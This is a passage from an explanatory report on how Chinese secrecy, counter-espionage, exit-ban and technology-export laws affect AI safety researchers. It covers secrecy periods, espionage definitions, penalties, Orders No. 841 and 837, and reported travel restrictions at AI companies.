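The post-employment secrecy period begins when someone leaves a secret-related post, whether or not they also leave the employer. The employer first gives them a reminder interview, has them sign a further undertaking, recovers classified documents and devices, cancels their access to classified systems and sets the length of the period (regulation, Article 53). During the period, the person may not break the rules on taking jobs or travelling abroad (Article 46).

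The 2010 law restricted which jobs people could take in this period but did not mention travel, as NPC Observer's comparison shows. The 2024 revision added a limit on travel and stated that the duty of secrecy continues after the period ends. The travel limit was not entirely new in practice, because in 2018 Nanchang Hangkong University already required former secret-holders to get approval to travel.

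Neither the law nor the regulation sets the length of the period. Xie Decheng's *涉密型雇员流动的法律规制* (2021), a law-journal article on the movement of employees who hold secrets, gives the secrecy administration's figures: two to three years for the core grade, one to two for the important grade and six months for the general grade. These figures predate the 2024 revision, so they may have changed. Henan province's secrecy rules, in force since February 2026, require employers to manage departures and foreign travel but don't set a length either.

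The employer chooses the exact length within the range. Xie thinks this gives employers too much power, since they tend to choose a long period to protect their trade secrets as well. The law does not define which jobs are off limits, so in practice employers decide that too, and Xie finds that they draw up long lists. An employee who objects has no obvious remedy, since it is unclear whether to bring a case against the employer or the secrecy authorities. Xie proposes an independent panel for each industry to settle such disputes.

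According to Xie, people who leave must report where they are going, and the employer then asks the secrecy authority in the city that holds their social insurance record to supervise them. That authority works with the local labour department and police. Someone who leaves without permission, or seriously breaks the rules during the period, can expect the employer to report them to the secrecy authorities, which may take unspecified "measures" with other departments (regulation, Article 54).

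A 2018 case involved a rocket researcher who left the Xi'an Aerospace Propulsion Institute for a private company, where his annual pay reportedly rose from 120,000 yuan to about a million. The institute said he was in the important grade, with a two-year secrecy period, and asked a labour arbitration commission to order him back to serve it there. Xie thinks the institute misunderstood the law, and found the same mistake at some state-owned defence companies. People can serve the period either in an unclassified post with the same employer before their contract ends, or after they resign.

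Xie cites a provision of the Civil Servant Law that bars civil servants from resigning while they are in a secret-related post or still within the secrecy period. The rule would apply to an official who moved from a ministry's AI office into a classified programme.

### Compensation

Article 43 now provides for "corresponding treatment or compensation" for secret-related personnel whose lawful rights suffer because of secrecy. The 2010 law and the 2023 draft stated only that these rights were legally protected. Article 55 of the regulation requires employers to set up a system for protecting them, but gives no amounts and refers to other state rules.

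The allowance employers pay can be very small. Nanchang Hangkong paid 300 yuan a month for the core grade, 200 for the important grade and 100 for the general grade. It stopped paying the month after the person signed an agreement on the post-employment period, which is when the limits on new jobs begin to cost them money.

Xie contrasts this with the treatment of ordinary trade secrets. A company can bar a departing engineer from joining a competitor for up to two years, but if the contract doesn't mention payment, an engineer who complies can claim 30% of their average monthly wage. Xie argued in 2021 that people who hold state secrets should receive something equivalent. The new clause in Article 43 gives them a better basis for requesting compensation, but doesn't let them calculate how much they would be paid.

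### Graduate students

Much safety research depends on graduate students. Separate Chinese government rules from 2016, on classified students and theses, cover students who take part directly in a classified project or come into contact with a fairly large number of secrets. Students who already have secret-related status from a job follow the staff rules instead.

The student applies, the supervisor confirms the application, and the university approves it and signs a secrecy agreement with the student. These steps should happen before the classified research begins or the student presents a thesis proposal. Foreign nationals and people with permanent or long-term residence rights abroad are ineligible. Students normally see only secret-level material, and the supervisor must apply to the university if a student needs access to highly secret material.

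A student can also end up with a classified thesis without joining a classified project. A student who independently chose a topic must ask the university, before the proposal stage, to classify the thesis if a leak would harm national security. Someone who wanted to study how well AI models can attack power grids would have to consider whether to make this request, though it may not be clear before the research starts whether the results will be dangerous.

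The daily restrictions resemble those on staff and are in some ways tighter. The university keeps the student's passport. The student needs approval to travel abroad, and must return the passport and submit a written report within a week of coming back. Even inside China, the student needs the supervisor's permission to take part in an academic event that involves foreign organisations or individuals. The student must write the classified parts of the thesis on a classified computer and may not keep a copy. Publishing a paper requires approval from both the supervisor and the university.

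Before graduating, the student returns all classified material, tells the university where they are going and signs another agreement. The national rules do not mention a post-employment secrecy period for students, but universities can add one. The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has such a period, during which former classified students may not work for foreign organisations' offices in China or for wholly foreign-owned companies. A graduate could break this rule by joining a foreign AI company's office in Beijing.

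Tsinghua University adopted its own version in 2021. When secrets come from an outside organisation's project, that organisation is in principle responsible for managing them, and the supervisor signs a secrecy undertaking. A Tsinghua student who did thesis research on a company's classified model could therefore answer mainly to the company's secrecy office.

These rules remain in use. In 2025 the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told its institutes to register classified theses by the end of March for that summer's degrees. The university has a separate procedure for unclassified theses whose publication it has agreed to delay.

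### A two-year project, then a job abroad

Lin, an imaginary safety researcher and Chinese citizen, joins a private AI company in January 2027 to test a highly secret model for dangerous abilities. She is one of the project's core technical staff, so the company puts her in the important grade. She passes vetting after declaring an old grant from a foreign charity. For two years she asks permission before each trip abroad and reports on it afterwards.

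In January 2029 a research institute in London offers her a job. If Xie's figures still apply, the company can set a secrecy period of one to two years, so she may have to wait until January 2031. Taking the job before the period ends would almost certainly break the limits on her employment, and she would also need travel approval to move to London. Officials might conceivably let her attend a four-day conference, but they seem less likely to approve a permanent move to a foreign employer. In the general grade she could have been free by July 2029, and in the core grade she might have had to wait until January 2032.

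Lin's best option may be to plan ahead. If the company agreed to move her to unclassified work in January 2029, the period could run while she drew a salary and published openly. She would still have to persuade the London employer to hold the job for her, which is a lot to ask in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

When the period ends, its limits on employment and travel end too, though officials have other ways to stop someone leaving the country. A highly secret result from 2028 could stay classified much longer, until 2048, and Lin could not describe it to her new colleagues during that time. Article 53 of the regulation also forbids secret-related personnel to use state secrets they know in work for another organisation. Lin could apply her general skill at testing models, but if she designed a test around a weakness she had seen only in the classified model, she might break the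 rule even if she told no one about it.

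## What the Counter-espionage Law adds to the secrecy rules

The State Secrets Law protects matters that an authority has designated as secret. The Counter-espionage Law also covers unclassified material if it relates to national security or interests and someone foreign is involved. Most AI safety researchers hold no state secrets, so the Counter-espionage Law is probably more relevant to them.

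### Six kinds of espionage

Article 4 lists six kinds of espionage. The table paraphrases the official translation in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023).

| Item | Conduct | Needs a spy organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activities that endanger China's national security | Yes |
| 2 | Joining a spy organisation, accepting a task from it or its agent, or going over to it | Yes |
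| 3 | Stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence or other material related to national security or interests; turning a state official against China | No, any foreign organisation or individual is enough |
| 4 | Attacking, entering, disrupting or controlling the networks of state bodies, organisations that handle secrets, or key infrastructure | Yes |
| 5 | Pointing out targets to an enemy | No, but there must be an enemy |
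| 6 | "Other espionage activities" | Not stated |

Items 1 and 4 cover acts by the spy organisation itself, by its agents, by people it directs or funds, and by people who collude with it.

Under the Chinese government's 2017 implementing rules, the Ministry of State Security decides which bodies are spy organisations and who their agents are. An agent is someone whom a spy organisation, or one of its members, directs, commissions or funds to endanger China's security. There does not seem to be a public list, and Japan's foreign ministry warns travellers that it is unclear which organisations and people qualify. The 2017 rules were written for the 2014 version of the law, so parts of them may be out of date, but they are still useful for terms that the 2023 revision kept.

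Item 3 matters most to researchers. The foreign party can be a university, a charity, a company or a private person. Under the 2017 rules, the Chinese branch of a foreign organisation counts as foreign, and so does anyone living in China without Chinese nationality, so a German postdoc working in Beijing is an "overseas individual".

A Chinese researcher comes under item 3 if a foreign party directs or funds the act, or if the researcher colludes with one. Collusion can mean establishing contact with foreigners and getting their help to carry out espionage. This definition is rather circular, since the contact counts only if the activity is already espionage, but it does mean that contact alone is not an offence.

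### What the 2023 revision changed

The legislature's drafters criticised the 2014 definition of espionage, first as unclear and then as too narrow, in reports that the Chinese government later published. The revision added cyber-espionage, going over to a spy organisation, and spying on a third country from China in a way that endangers China's security. It also widened the range of protected material, which the drafters called a "moderate" expansion.

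The 2014 law covered state secrets and intelligence. Item 3 now adds any other "document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". NCSC, the American government's counter-intelligence centre, points out that the law does not define these terms, and concludes that almost anything could qualify. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, suggests looking at the examples in a Chinese national standard for identifying "important data", a category from data-security law. These examples are a sensible place to start, but the standard is recommended rather than mandatory and has a different purpose.

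The second draft, from December 2022, made it espionage to give a spy organisation information about security weaknesses in key infrastructure, which would have been awkward for safety researchers. Some legislators, officials, academics and members of the public wanted the provision to specify forms of cyber-espionage, and legislators replaced it with the current item 4, which lists attacks, intrusions and sabotage. Someone who tells a foreigner about a weakness that an AI model has found in power-grid software does not come under item 4 for that alone. Item 3 could still apply, because the weakness plainly relates to national security.

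### Intelligence and the Criminal Law

The heaviest penalties come from the Criminal Law. Article 111 punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides state secrets or intelligence for a foreign organisation or person. In a 2001 interpretation of this article, which appears in CECC's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*, the Supreme People's Court defined intelligence as matters that bear on national security and interests and are either not yet public or, under the relevant rules, should not become public.

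Unclassified material could therefore already lead to prison well before 2023. For unpublished research, the revision changed less than the American summary suggests, because an unpublished result that bears on national security arguably already counted as intelligence. The "other" category is new mainly because it does not require the material to be non-public. On a literal reading, someone could commit espionage with a collection of published documents, although it is hard to see how anyone could "steal" or "spy out" something already on the internet.

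Article 111 still mentions only secrets and intelligence. If a researcher supplies material that is neither, the state security authorities could impose administrative penalties under the Counter-espionage Law, but the researcher should not be convicted under Article 111.

The court's interpretation sets the sentences for Article 111 as follows.

| Sentence | What the person supplied |
|---|---|
| Up to five years in prison, or a lighter penalty | A matter at the secret level, or intelligence |
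| Five to ten years | A highly secret matter, three or more at the secret level, or anything that causes other serious harm |
| Ten years to life | A top secret matter, three or more highly secret ones, or anything that causes other especially serious harm |

Courts can impose the death penalty in the gravest cases. For unclassified intelligence, the sentence depends on how much harm the court finds.

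A missing secrecy stamp is a weak defence. Under the court's interpretation, anyone who supplies unmarked material to a foreigner is treated as having supplied a state secret if they know, or should know, that it bears on national security.

Article 398 of the Criminal Law punishes deliberate or negligent disclosure in breach of the secrecy law. It protects only state secrets, and applies to officials and, by extension, to others. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven in especially serious cases.

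Under the court's interpretation, sending intelligence to a foreign recipient over the internet falls under Article 111. Posting state secrets publicly online falls under Article 398 if the circumstances are serious, but the interpretation has no matching rule for posting intelligence. A researcher with a sensitive but unclassified result might therefore face more legal risk by emailing it to one colleague in London than by publishing it. Relying on this would be unwise, because a prosecutor could argue that a public post also supplies it to foreigners.

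### Penalties short of prosecution

A person whose espionage does not amount to a crime can receive a warning, a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, or up to 15 days' detention with a fine. If they made at least 50,000 yuan from it, the fine is one to five times the gain (Article 54 in China Daily's text). People who knowingly help a spy with information, money, technology or labour face the same penalties. For an organisation, the ordinary maximum fine is 500,000 yuan, and the ministry can advise regulators to suspend its business or revoke its licences.

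Before imposing a penalty, the authorities must tell the person and hear their defence. Anyone who disagrees with the decision has 60 days to ask for reconsideration and can then sue within 15 days of the result (Article 68). Foreigners have less protection. The ministry can order them to leave or can deport them, and deportation brings a ten-year ban on returning. Its decision on that punishment is final.

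### Three cases in which nothing is classified

A researcher at a Shanghai university writes a set of questions for testing AI models and emails the unpublished dataset to a foreign government's AI safety institute. Item 3 could apply because the institute is a foreign organisation, even though it is not a spy agency.

Whether a test set relates to national security depends largely on its questions. A set that tests whether models can attack industrial control systems does on almost any reading, whereas a set about arithmetic does not. Article 4 also requires that the researcher provided the data *illegally*, but does not define what makes a transfer of unclassified data illegal. Presumably the sender must have broken some other rule, such as one on secrecy review, data exports or export licences. Written approval from the university would therefore help the researcher a lot.

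If the researcher sent the questions unprompted and got nothing in return, there may also be no collusion. That would not help under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, which requires only that the material be supplied to a foreigner. The dataset is unpublished, so it would count as intelligence if it bore on national security and interests. The safest course is to get approval and publish the dataset before sharing it.

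Accepting a foreign grant is not espionage under any of the six items, but the grant supplies the foreign link that item 3 requires. For example, the funder might ask for quarterly reports with unpublished results. If those results relate to national security and the researcher has no permission to send them, an official could describe the reports as material illegally provided by someone funded by a foreign organisation.

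A more remote danger is that the ministry identifies the funder as an agent of a spy organisation. Accepting a task from an agent is espionage under item 2, which does not mention whether the researcher knew who was behind the money, whereas the provision on helping a spy does require knowledge. If officials treated a 300,000-yuan grant as illegal gains, the fine would be between 300,000 and 1.5 million yuan. An ordinary grant from a well-known charity, for work that the researcher will publish anyway, seems fairly safe under this law.

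**A paid consultation.** A consultant offers an engineer 3,000 yuan for an hour's talk about how many chips a laboratory has and how heavily it uses them. This is the riskiest of the three. Computing power has obvious strategic value, laboratories rarely publish full figures, and the engineer has probably not asked permission. If the client is foreign, the conversation could fall under item 3 and Article 111. A Chinese consultant acting as intermediary would not remove the foreign link if the foreign client was paying for the information.

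Prosecutors could also avoid the espionage question by bringing a trade-secrets charge, which did not require them to prove a link to national security. China's prosecutors described a similar case in their March 2026 report to the legislature. An engineer named Zhang left a semiconductor company in October 2022 and then gave details of its production process in consulting interviews, knowing that the clients included foreign organisations. Prosecutors in Zhejiang charged him with illegally providing trade secrets to foreign parties, and a court sent him to prison in May 2025.

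### What investigators can do

State security officers on a counter-espionage task have wide powers over people who are not suspects. With approval from the head of a city-level or higher state security office, they can inspect the electronic equipment and programs of "relevant" individuals and organisations (Article 25). They can also read and take relevant documents and data (Article 26). These powers could cover a researcher's laptop, model files and correspondence with foreign co-authors. Article 26 limits the officers to what their task requires, but they are best placed to judge what that is.

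Officers can summon someone who has violated the law and question them for up to eight hours. The limit rises to 24 hours if the case is complicated and the person may face detention or is suspected of a crime. Back-to-back summonses are illegal. Officers must tell the person's family the reason for the summons, unless they cannot reach the family or think that telling them might hinder the investigation (Article 27). These limits apply only to the administrative summons. If officers find a possible crime, they open a criminal case, and the Criminal Procedure Law then governs custody.

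Article 33 allows two kinds of exit ban. A state security office at provincial level or higher can have the border authorities stop anyone suspected of espionage from leaving, including foreigners. The ministry can also stop a Chinese citizen who might harm national security after leaving, even without suspecting them of anything. This could apply to a researcher who knows a great deal and has accepted a job abroad. The second kind of ban lasts for "a certain period", with no maximum. The authorities must lift either kind once the reason for it no longer exists. A separate 2026 regulation also covers exit bans.

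The 2017 rules already let state security offices stop suspects from leaving. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that most of the powers added in 2023 were already in other Chinese laws, including those on administrative and criminal procedure. Including them in this law makes it easier for state security officers to use them before any criminal case exists.

### Duties to report and cooperate

Citizens and organisations that discover espionage must report it promptly (Article 16). They must also support counter-espionage work and keep what they learn about it secret (Article 8). When officers investigate espionage or collect evidence, the people concerned must answer truthfully and may not refuse (Article 32).

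The law requires people to report espionage but sets no specific penalty for failing to report a colleague. However, anyone who knows that another person is committing the crime of espionage and refuses to give investigators information or evidence faces up to ten days' detention and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (Article 60). Refusing access to data brings penalties under the Data Security Law.

A researcher could therefore have to tell state security officers what a foreign colleague said at a workshop, and be unable to tell the colleague that they had done so. Article 32 makes no exception for academic confidentiality or for promises to anonymous sources.

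The law also requires every organisation to educate its staff about espionage and take precautions against it. Those that the authorities designate as "key entities" must also check on former employees who are still in a post-employment secrecy period (Article 18). Managers can face discipline if their precautions fail badly, which gives a sensitive laboratory a reason to discourage even foreign contacts that the law allows.

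### Known cases against scientists and academics

The public usually learns little about actual cases beyond a name, an allegation and perhaps the sentence imposed. The conviction of the geologist Xue Feng is unusual because outsiders know roughly what information was at issue.

The cases of academics based in Japan are typical. Yuan Keqin, a Chinese historian at Hokkaido University of Education, disappeared on a visit to China in 2019. In 2020 the Chinese foreign ministry said that he was under investigation for espionage and had confessed, but it did not publish the evidence. The Japanese press reported in 2024 that two more Chinese professors at Japanese universities, Hu Shiyun and Fan Yuntao, had gone missing on trips to China in 2023, but named no charge against either. Chinese authorities held Nobu Iwatani, a Japanese historian at Hokkaido University, for about two months in 2019 before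 releasing him. They said he had material involving state secrets in his hotel room.

Business cases are almost as opaque. CISTEC reported in May 2025 that a Chinese court had sentenced a Japanese man with a long career in the chemical industry to 12 years for spying. It also described a Japanese woman who served a six-year sentence for espionage after a business trip, although the information involved was not a state secret. Her case is evidence that courts imprison people over unclassified information. Both cases involve foreigners, however, and neither concerns AI. There seems to be no public case against an AI safety researcher.

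The Ministry of State Security also publicises cases, usually on its WeChat account. A selection by Japan's foreign ministry includes several that resemble fieldwork. In one, a foreigner acting for a foreign organisation collected wild plants and seeds in nature reserves and shipped them abroad illegally. In another, people installed instruments in wetlands and forests and gathered confidential geographic, weather and biological data. These summaries give only the security ministry's account and were presumably chosen to educate the public, so they are a better guide to what worries the ministry than to what a court would decide.

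### Warnings to researchers

In May 2025 the ministry addressed academics directly. According to GMT8 Press' *University scholars smuggled sensitive classified data for publication in journals!* (2025), a translation of its notice, the ministry said that foreign organisations were spying on areas including technology, and that some people in China knew too little about the law and were illegally sending data abroad for personal ends. Its example was Li, a scholar at a Chinese university who had contacted a foreign party on their own initiative.

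Li's case shows that academic ambition is no excuse for sending classified data to a journal. The headline describes the data as classified, so the case does not show that the ministry objects to sending ordinary research data. AI safety researchers could still find the case uncomfortable, because reviewers often want to see the data behind a result, and the submission may go to a foreign editor long before the paper is public.

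The ministry's better-known statements on AI in 2026 were the OpenClaw manual and Chen Yixin's article on software vulnerabilities, and neither was a warning to researchers.

### Is the law too vague?

Foreign governments have objected mainly to the breadth of Article 4. When the revision took effect, the US State Department said the changes would "greatly expand the scope" of what Beijing considers espionage, according to HKFP's *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023). NCSC named academics and researchers among those facing legal uncertainty. Backer (2023) calls the law's provisions "often ambiguous" and notes that regulations and administrative practice supply the detail.

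The Ministry of State Security has defended the revision more than once. In February 2024 it argued that the revision was clear and proportionate, and that other countries have spy laws too, including America's Espionage Act of 1917 and Britain's National Security Act of 2023. It also pointed out that the legislature had published the draft for comment. The comparison with other countries supports having a spy law, but it does little to explain what "other" data means.

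In a second, more specific reply in April 2025, the ministry said that each of the six categories in Article 4 has clear criteria and that this reduces arbitrariness. That is hard to accept for the sixth category, "other espionage activities", which has no criteria.

In the same reply, the ministry assures readers that they have not committed espionage as long as they do not act for foreign spy organisations or their agents and do not spy out, steal, buy or illegally provide state secrets or intelligence. This assurance is narrower than Article 4 because it leaves out the "other" documents and data that the revision added. The ministry may not intend to use that part of the definition much, or it may have simplified the law for a general audience. Either way, a WeChat article does not bind a court.

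The ministry is clearer about procedure. In April 2024 it published its rules for administrative enforcement and criminal investigations for the first time, and it has a hotline for complaints about its officers. These make it easier to tell whether an officer has followed the proper steps, but they don't help a researcher decide in advance whether a dataset relates to national interests.

### What the case numbers can show

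Neither the prosecutors nor the courts gave a figure for espionage in their March 2026 reports. The Supreme People's Court includes crimes against national security in an "other" category, together with crimes against defence interests. That category made up 0.02% of first-instance criminal cases in 2025. Courts finished about 1.56 million criminal cases that year, so the category contained at most about 400 cases, even allowing for rounding.

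Espionage can account for only part of that. In 2025 prosecutors charged 362 people with crimes against defence interests, and the national security cases also include subversion and separatism. The court's report does not say whether its figures include every secret trial, but if they are complete, a conviction for espionage is very rare in a country of 1.4 billion people.

The figures omit a lot that matters to researchers. Administrative fines and short detentions never reach a criminal court, and an exit ban or a day of questioning need not lead to a charge. Zhang's consulting case would count as a crime against the market economy, and a leak under Article 398 as dereliction of duty. The figures also don't count researchers who have turned down a foreign collaboration because they could not tell whether it was legal.

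## Travel and passport controls on researchers who hold no secrets

Someone who holds no state secrets does not need exit approval under the State Secrets Law, but may still be unable to leave China. A government body may have issued an exit ban, which border officers enforce. Officials may have told the person, without publishing any rule, to ask permission before each trip. Or the employer may be holding the person's passport. These restrictions differ greatly in legal force, though news reports often treat them as the same thing.

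Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, distinguish internal travel rules from exit bans in a commentary on the newest exit rules. An official who travels without their organisation's approval, or fails to hand back a passport that the organisation keeps, has generally broken an internal rule. Border officers can enforce an exit ban only if a competent authority has formally imposed one and notified the immigration authorities. The employer's approval doesn't guarantee that the official can leave, because another authority can still impose a lawful ban.

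### Exit bans under the 2012 law

Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) bars a Chinese citizen from leaving if

- they have no valid travel documents, or evade border inspection,
- they are serving a criminal sentence, or are a suspect or defendant in a criminal case,
- a court has barred them because of an unresolved civil case,
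- they are still within a set period after certain border offences or after another country sent them back,
- a department of the State Council decides that national security or interests may suffer, or
- another law or State Council regulation forbids it.

The fifth ground is the broadest for researchers. It requires only a ministry's decision that the departure may do harm, so it can apply to people who have committed no offence and have no access to secrets. It has been in force since July 2013 and predates concerns about AI engineers. The Counter-espionage Law separately provides for exit bans in spying investigations.

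The last ground lets the State Council add to the list without going back to the legislature, and it did so in 2026.

### The three new grounds in Order No. 841

On 31 July 2026 the government announced State Council Order No. 841, a regulation on exit and entry that took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Much of it concerns travel warnings, foreigners' visas and the agencies that help people apply for documents, but Article 4 adds three grounds for stopping Chinese citizens from leaving the country. The table is based on the Chinese text and English translation of the order (State Council, 2026) that the newsletter Sinocism published.

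| Conduct | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally, if the person received administrative detention for it | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years from the person's return to China |
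| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger national industrial or technological security | The Commerce Ministry or another State Council department | Not stated |

Document fraud has little to do with research, but the ground on conduct abroad could affect a researcher on a foreign fellowship. It covers "unlawful" as well as criminal activity and does not require a conviction. The English summary in Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) describes this ground more narrowly than the regulation does, referring to people who have "committed crimes overseas".

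Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, objects that officials can impose this ban without a court, charge, defence or verdict. Its *Weekly Brief* (2026) adds that people will not know they are trapped until they have come home, because the decision follows their return. Article 4 specifies only when the ban starts, and officials could make the decision before then. Even so, the group's fear is reasonable, because the regulation doesn't require officials to warn anyone who is still abroad.

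The technology ground applies only if a citizen has broken a rule and the breach may endanger industrial or technological security. Neither condition is very demanding, since "may endanger" requires no actual harm and "or other regulations" could include rules on exporting data. Unlike the document fraud ground, this one requires no earlier penalty, so the Commerce Ministry could apparently decide for itself that a citizen had broken a rule and impose the ban at the same time.

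The lack of a time limit also matters. Article 65 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law requires the body that imposed a ban to lift it promptly once the reason for it no longer exists. This works well enough for an unpaid court debt, but it is harder to say when someone who knows how to train a frontier model stops being a danger to technological security, though their knowledge does go out of date.

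Some news reports open without the condition that the person must have broken a rule. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) first says that the rules bar citizens "deemed a potential threat to national technology security", and mentions violations only further down. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail article that ChinaTechNews reposted, begins with people "deemed a risk". The new ground does not cover a researcher who has followed the export rules, however much they know.

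### Occupation alone, and the official assurance

Song and Guan conclude that officials may not stop a person from leaving "solely by reason of his or her occupation or employer". That is a fair reading of the technology ground, but it protects researchers less than it seems to, because the older national-security ground in Article 12 requires no breach of any rule. A ministry using that ground would still have to find that the particular person's departure posed a danger, but unpublished knowledge from a job at a frontier laboratory might be enough. Song and Guan list AI research staff among those who should take particular care. They advise key technical staff to check before a trip whether what they plan to discuss is controlled, and to keep a record of the check.

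Many bans on Chinese citizens could already have rested on the older, broad ground in Article 12, which weakens one criticism from Taiwan. Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, told reporters that the new rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal basis, according to Reuters. His other complaint, that the rules give enforcement agencies more discretion, is easier to support.

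A week before the rules took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China tried to reassure ordinary travellers. It said in an online post that the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech* (2026), an Associated Press story. This is surely true for most people, since China recorded more than 697 million border crossings in 2025. But the Cyberspace Administration polices the internet, and its post does not bind the Commerce Ministry.

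### Written notice

Article 6 of Order No. 841 requires the body that imposes an exit ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban, and how to challenge it. This is an improvement for someone who might otherwise be told only that "the system" will not let them through.

However, officials need not notify the person if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". This wide exception will often cover a ban meant to protect technological security. Border officers tell the traveller only what the deciding body's notice contains. A researcher could therefore first learn of a ban at the airport and be told little about it there.

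Article 6 requires notice to people whom an authority has already decided to bar, but sets no deadline for it. Song and Guan describe the notice as coming before the restriction, though the article does not require that order.

Article 3 also requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons for their trip, and immigration officers may ask for documents and electronic data to verify them. If a traveller gives false information, such as describing a job interview at a foreign AI company as a holiday, officers can refuse a travel document or stop the trip.

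### When know-how becomes an export

The technology ground depends on other rules that determine when sharing knowledge counts as an export. China's regulations on technology imports and exports define a technology export as a transfer out of China through trade, investment or economic and technological cooperation. That includes passing on know-how and providing technical services, even if nothing physical crosses the border. Song and Guan suggest that companies check whether cloud storage, remote access, conversations or portable devices could amount to a transfer.

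The ministries of commerce (MOFCOM) and science (MOST) maintain the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), which determines whether the transfer needs permission. Nobody may export a technology on the prohibited list. Exporting a technology on the much longer restricted list requires a licence, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) explains. The catalogue dates from 2001, and the ministries revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025.

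The 2020 revision restricted several AI technologies, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis, speech synthesis, automated marking of exams, and interactive interfaces, such as those that recognise speech. The 2025 revision mainly added battery technology, so these entries presumably still apply. None obviously covers training a large language model, although an official might argue that a chatbot is an interactive interface. Methods for testing whether a model is dangerous are even less clearly covered.

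Technology with both civilian and military uses comes under the separate export-control system, according to the Chinese government's notice of the 2025 revision. That system has its own list and licences. It can apply inside China, because the Export Control Law covers supplying a controlled item to a foreign organisation or individual as well as sending it abroad. If a technique were on the dual-use list, explaining it to a visiting British professor in Beijing could need a licence.

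A researcher would also have to check the new Chinese export controls on AI that Concordia AI analysed in late October 2026.

How researchers share their work matters as well as its subject. A joint project with a foreign laboratory or paid advice to a foreign company fits naturally under the words "technological cooperation". A conference talk about a published paper fits less well, because it has no buyer or partner and transfers nothing that the audience could not already read.

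### Sending staff abroad under Order No. 837

A second State Council regulation, Order No. 837 on outbound investment, deals with companies that take technology abroad by moving people. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 5 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026).

Article 13 bars investors from transferring export-prohibited technology, services or data by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging training overseas. They need authorisation to transfer restricted technology in these ways. The wording comes from the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*.

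A Chinese developer that opens a laboratory in Singapore and sends three engineers to rebuild its speech-recognition system there may need a licence, even if it has shipped nothing. Reed Smith (2026), an international law firm, says earlier rules on outbound investment did not deal with the deployment and training of staff in this way. Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) lists AI among the fields in which a Chinese partner's technical contribution may need authorisation, or may not be transferable at all.

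The order applies only to outbound investment, including investment by individuals who live in China, so it does not cover giving a lecture in Paris. Article 13 also does not forbid companies to send staff abroad, provided that the staff do not carry controlled technology with them.

Three other Han Kun lawyers, Chen, Duan and Xie, connect the two orders in *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (2026). They argue that the technology ground in Order No. 841 helps to enforce Article 13 at the border, and they advise companies to review the trips of technical staff as part of export-control checks.

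The link between Article 13 and an exit ban under Order No. 841 is weaker for an employee, because the article places its duty on the investor, usually the company, while the ban requires that the citizen has broken a rule. An engineer who went to Singapore on a manager's instructions could argue that only the company was at fault. Officials might reply that the engineer personally exported the technology without a licence, and neither order settles the point.

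The financial penalties fall on the company and its managers. Prohibited investments include those that use technology banned from export. A company that refuses an official order to abandon a prohibited investment is fined 0.5% to 1% of the sum invested. Those directly responsible can each be fined 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to Charltons.

### Reported instructions to AI companies

None of the published rules requires staff at private AI companies to ask permission before travelling. Song and Guan state that Order No. 841 did not create a new exit-approval system. But since 2025 news organisations have reported that some people in the industry do need permission. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and other outlets have often repeated them inaccurately.

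In early March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had begun warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travel to the United States. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, which summarises that report, says officials feared that experts would leak sensitive information, that American companies would buy valuable technology, or that the American authorities would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. It says the Chinese authorities advised executives to visit the United States and its allies only when absolutely necessary, but had not imposed an outright ban.

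Later that month, insiders cited by The Decoder said that DeepSeek, which had become famous that January for its R1 model, had employees working on AI models who had to hand in their passports and could no longer travel freely abroad. It was unclear how many of the company's roughly 130 staff were affected, or whether DeepSeek or the authorities had ordered the restrictions. The difference matters legally, because a decision by DeepSeek would be a staff policy, perhaps intended to stop competitors from hiring its engineers, while an order from officials would mean the company was carrying out an unpublished instruction.

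Chinese state organisations often hold the passports of officials and senior staff. Reuters reported in 2023 that civil servants and employees of state-linked companies faced tighter limits on private trips. A university professor who manages a research institute may be subject to such rules, since Chinese law counts managers in publicly funded research bodies as public officials. Private companies do not usually hold staff passports. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully, but an engineer who has agreed to a company's policy, or who wants to keep the job, is unlikely to dispute whether the policy is lawful.

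On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the restrictions extended to Alibaba as well as DeepSeek. According to the Australian technology magazine Information Age, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that many people in advanced AI work, including start-up founders, researchers and executives, would need official approval before going abroad. The authorities had chosen people for the list by how important their work was to the country, rather than by seniority alone. The sources did not specify how widely the rule applied or which jobs it covered, and neither company commented.

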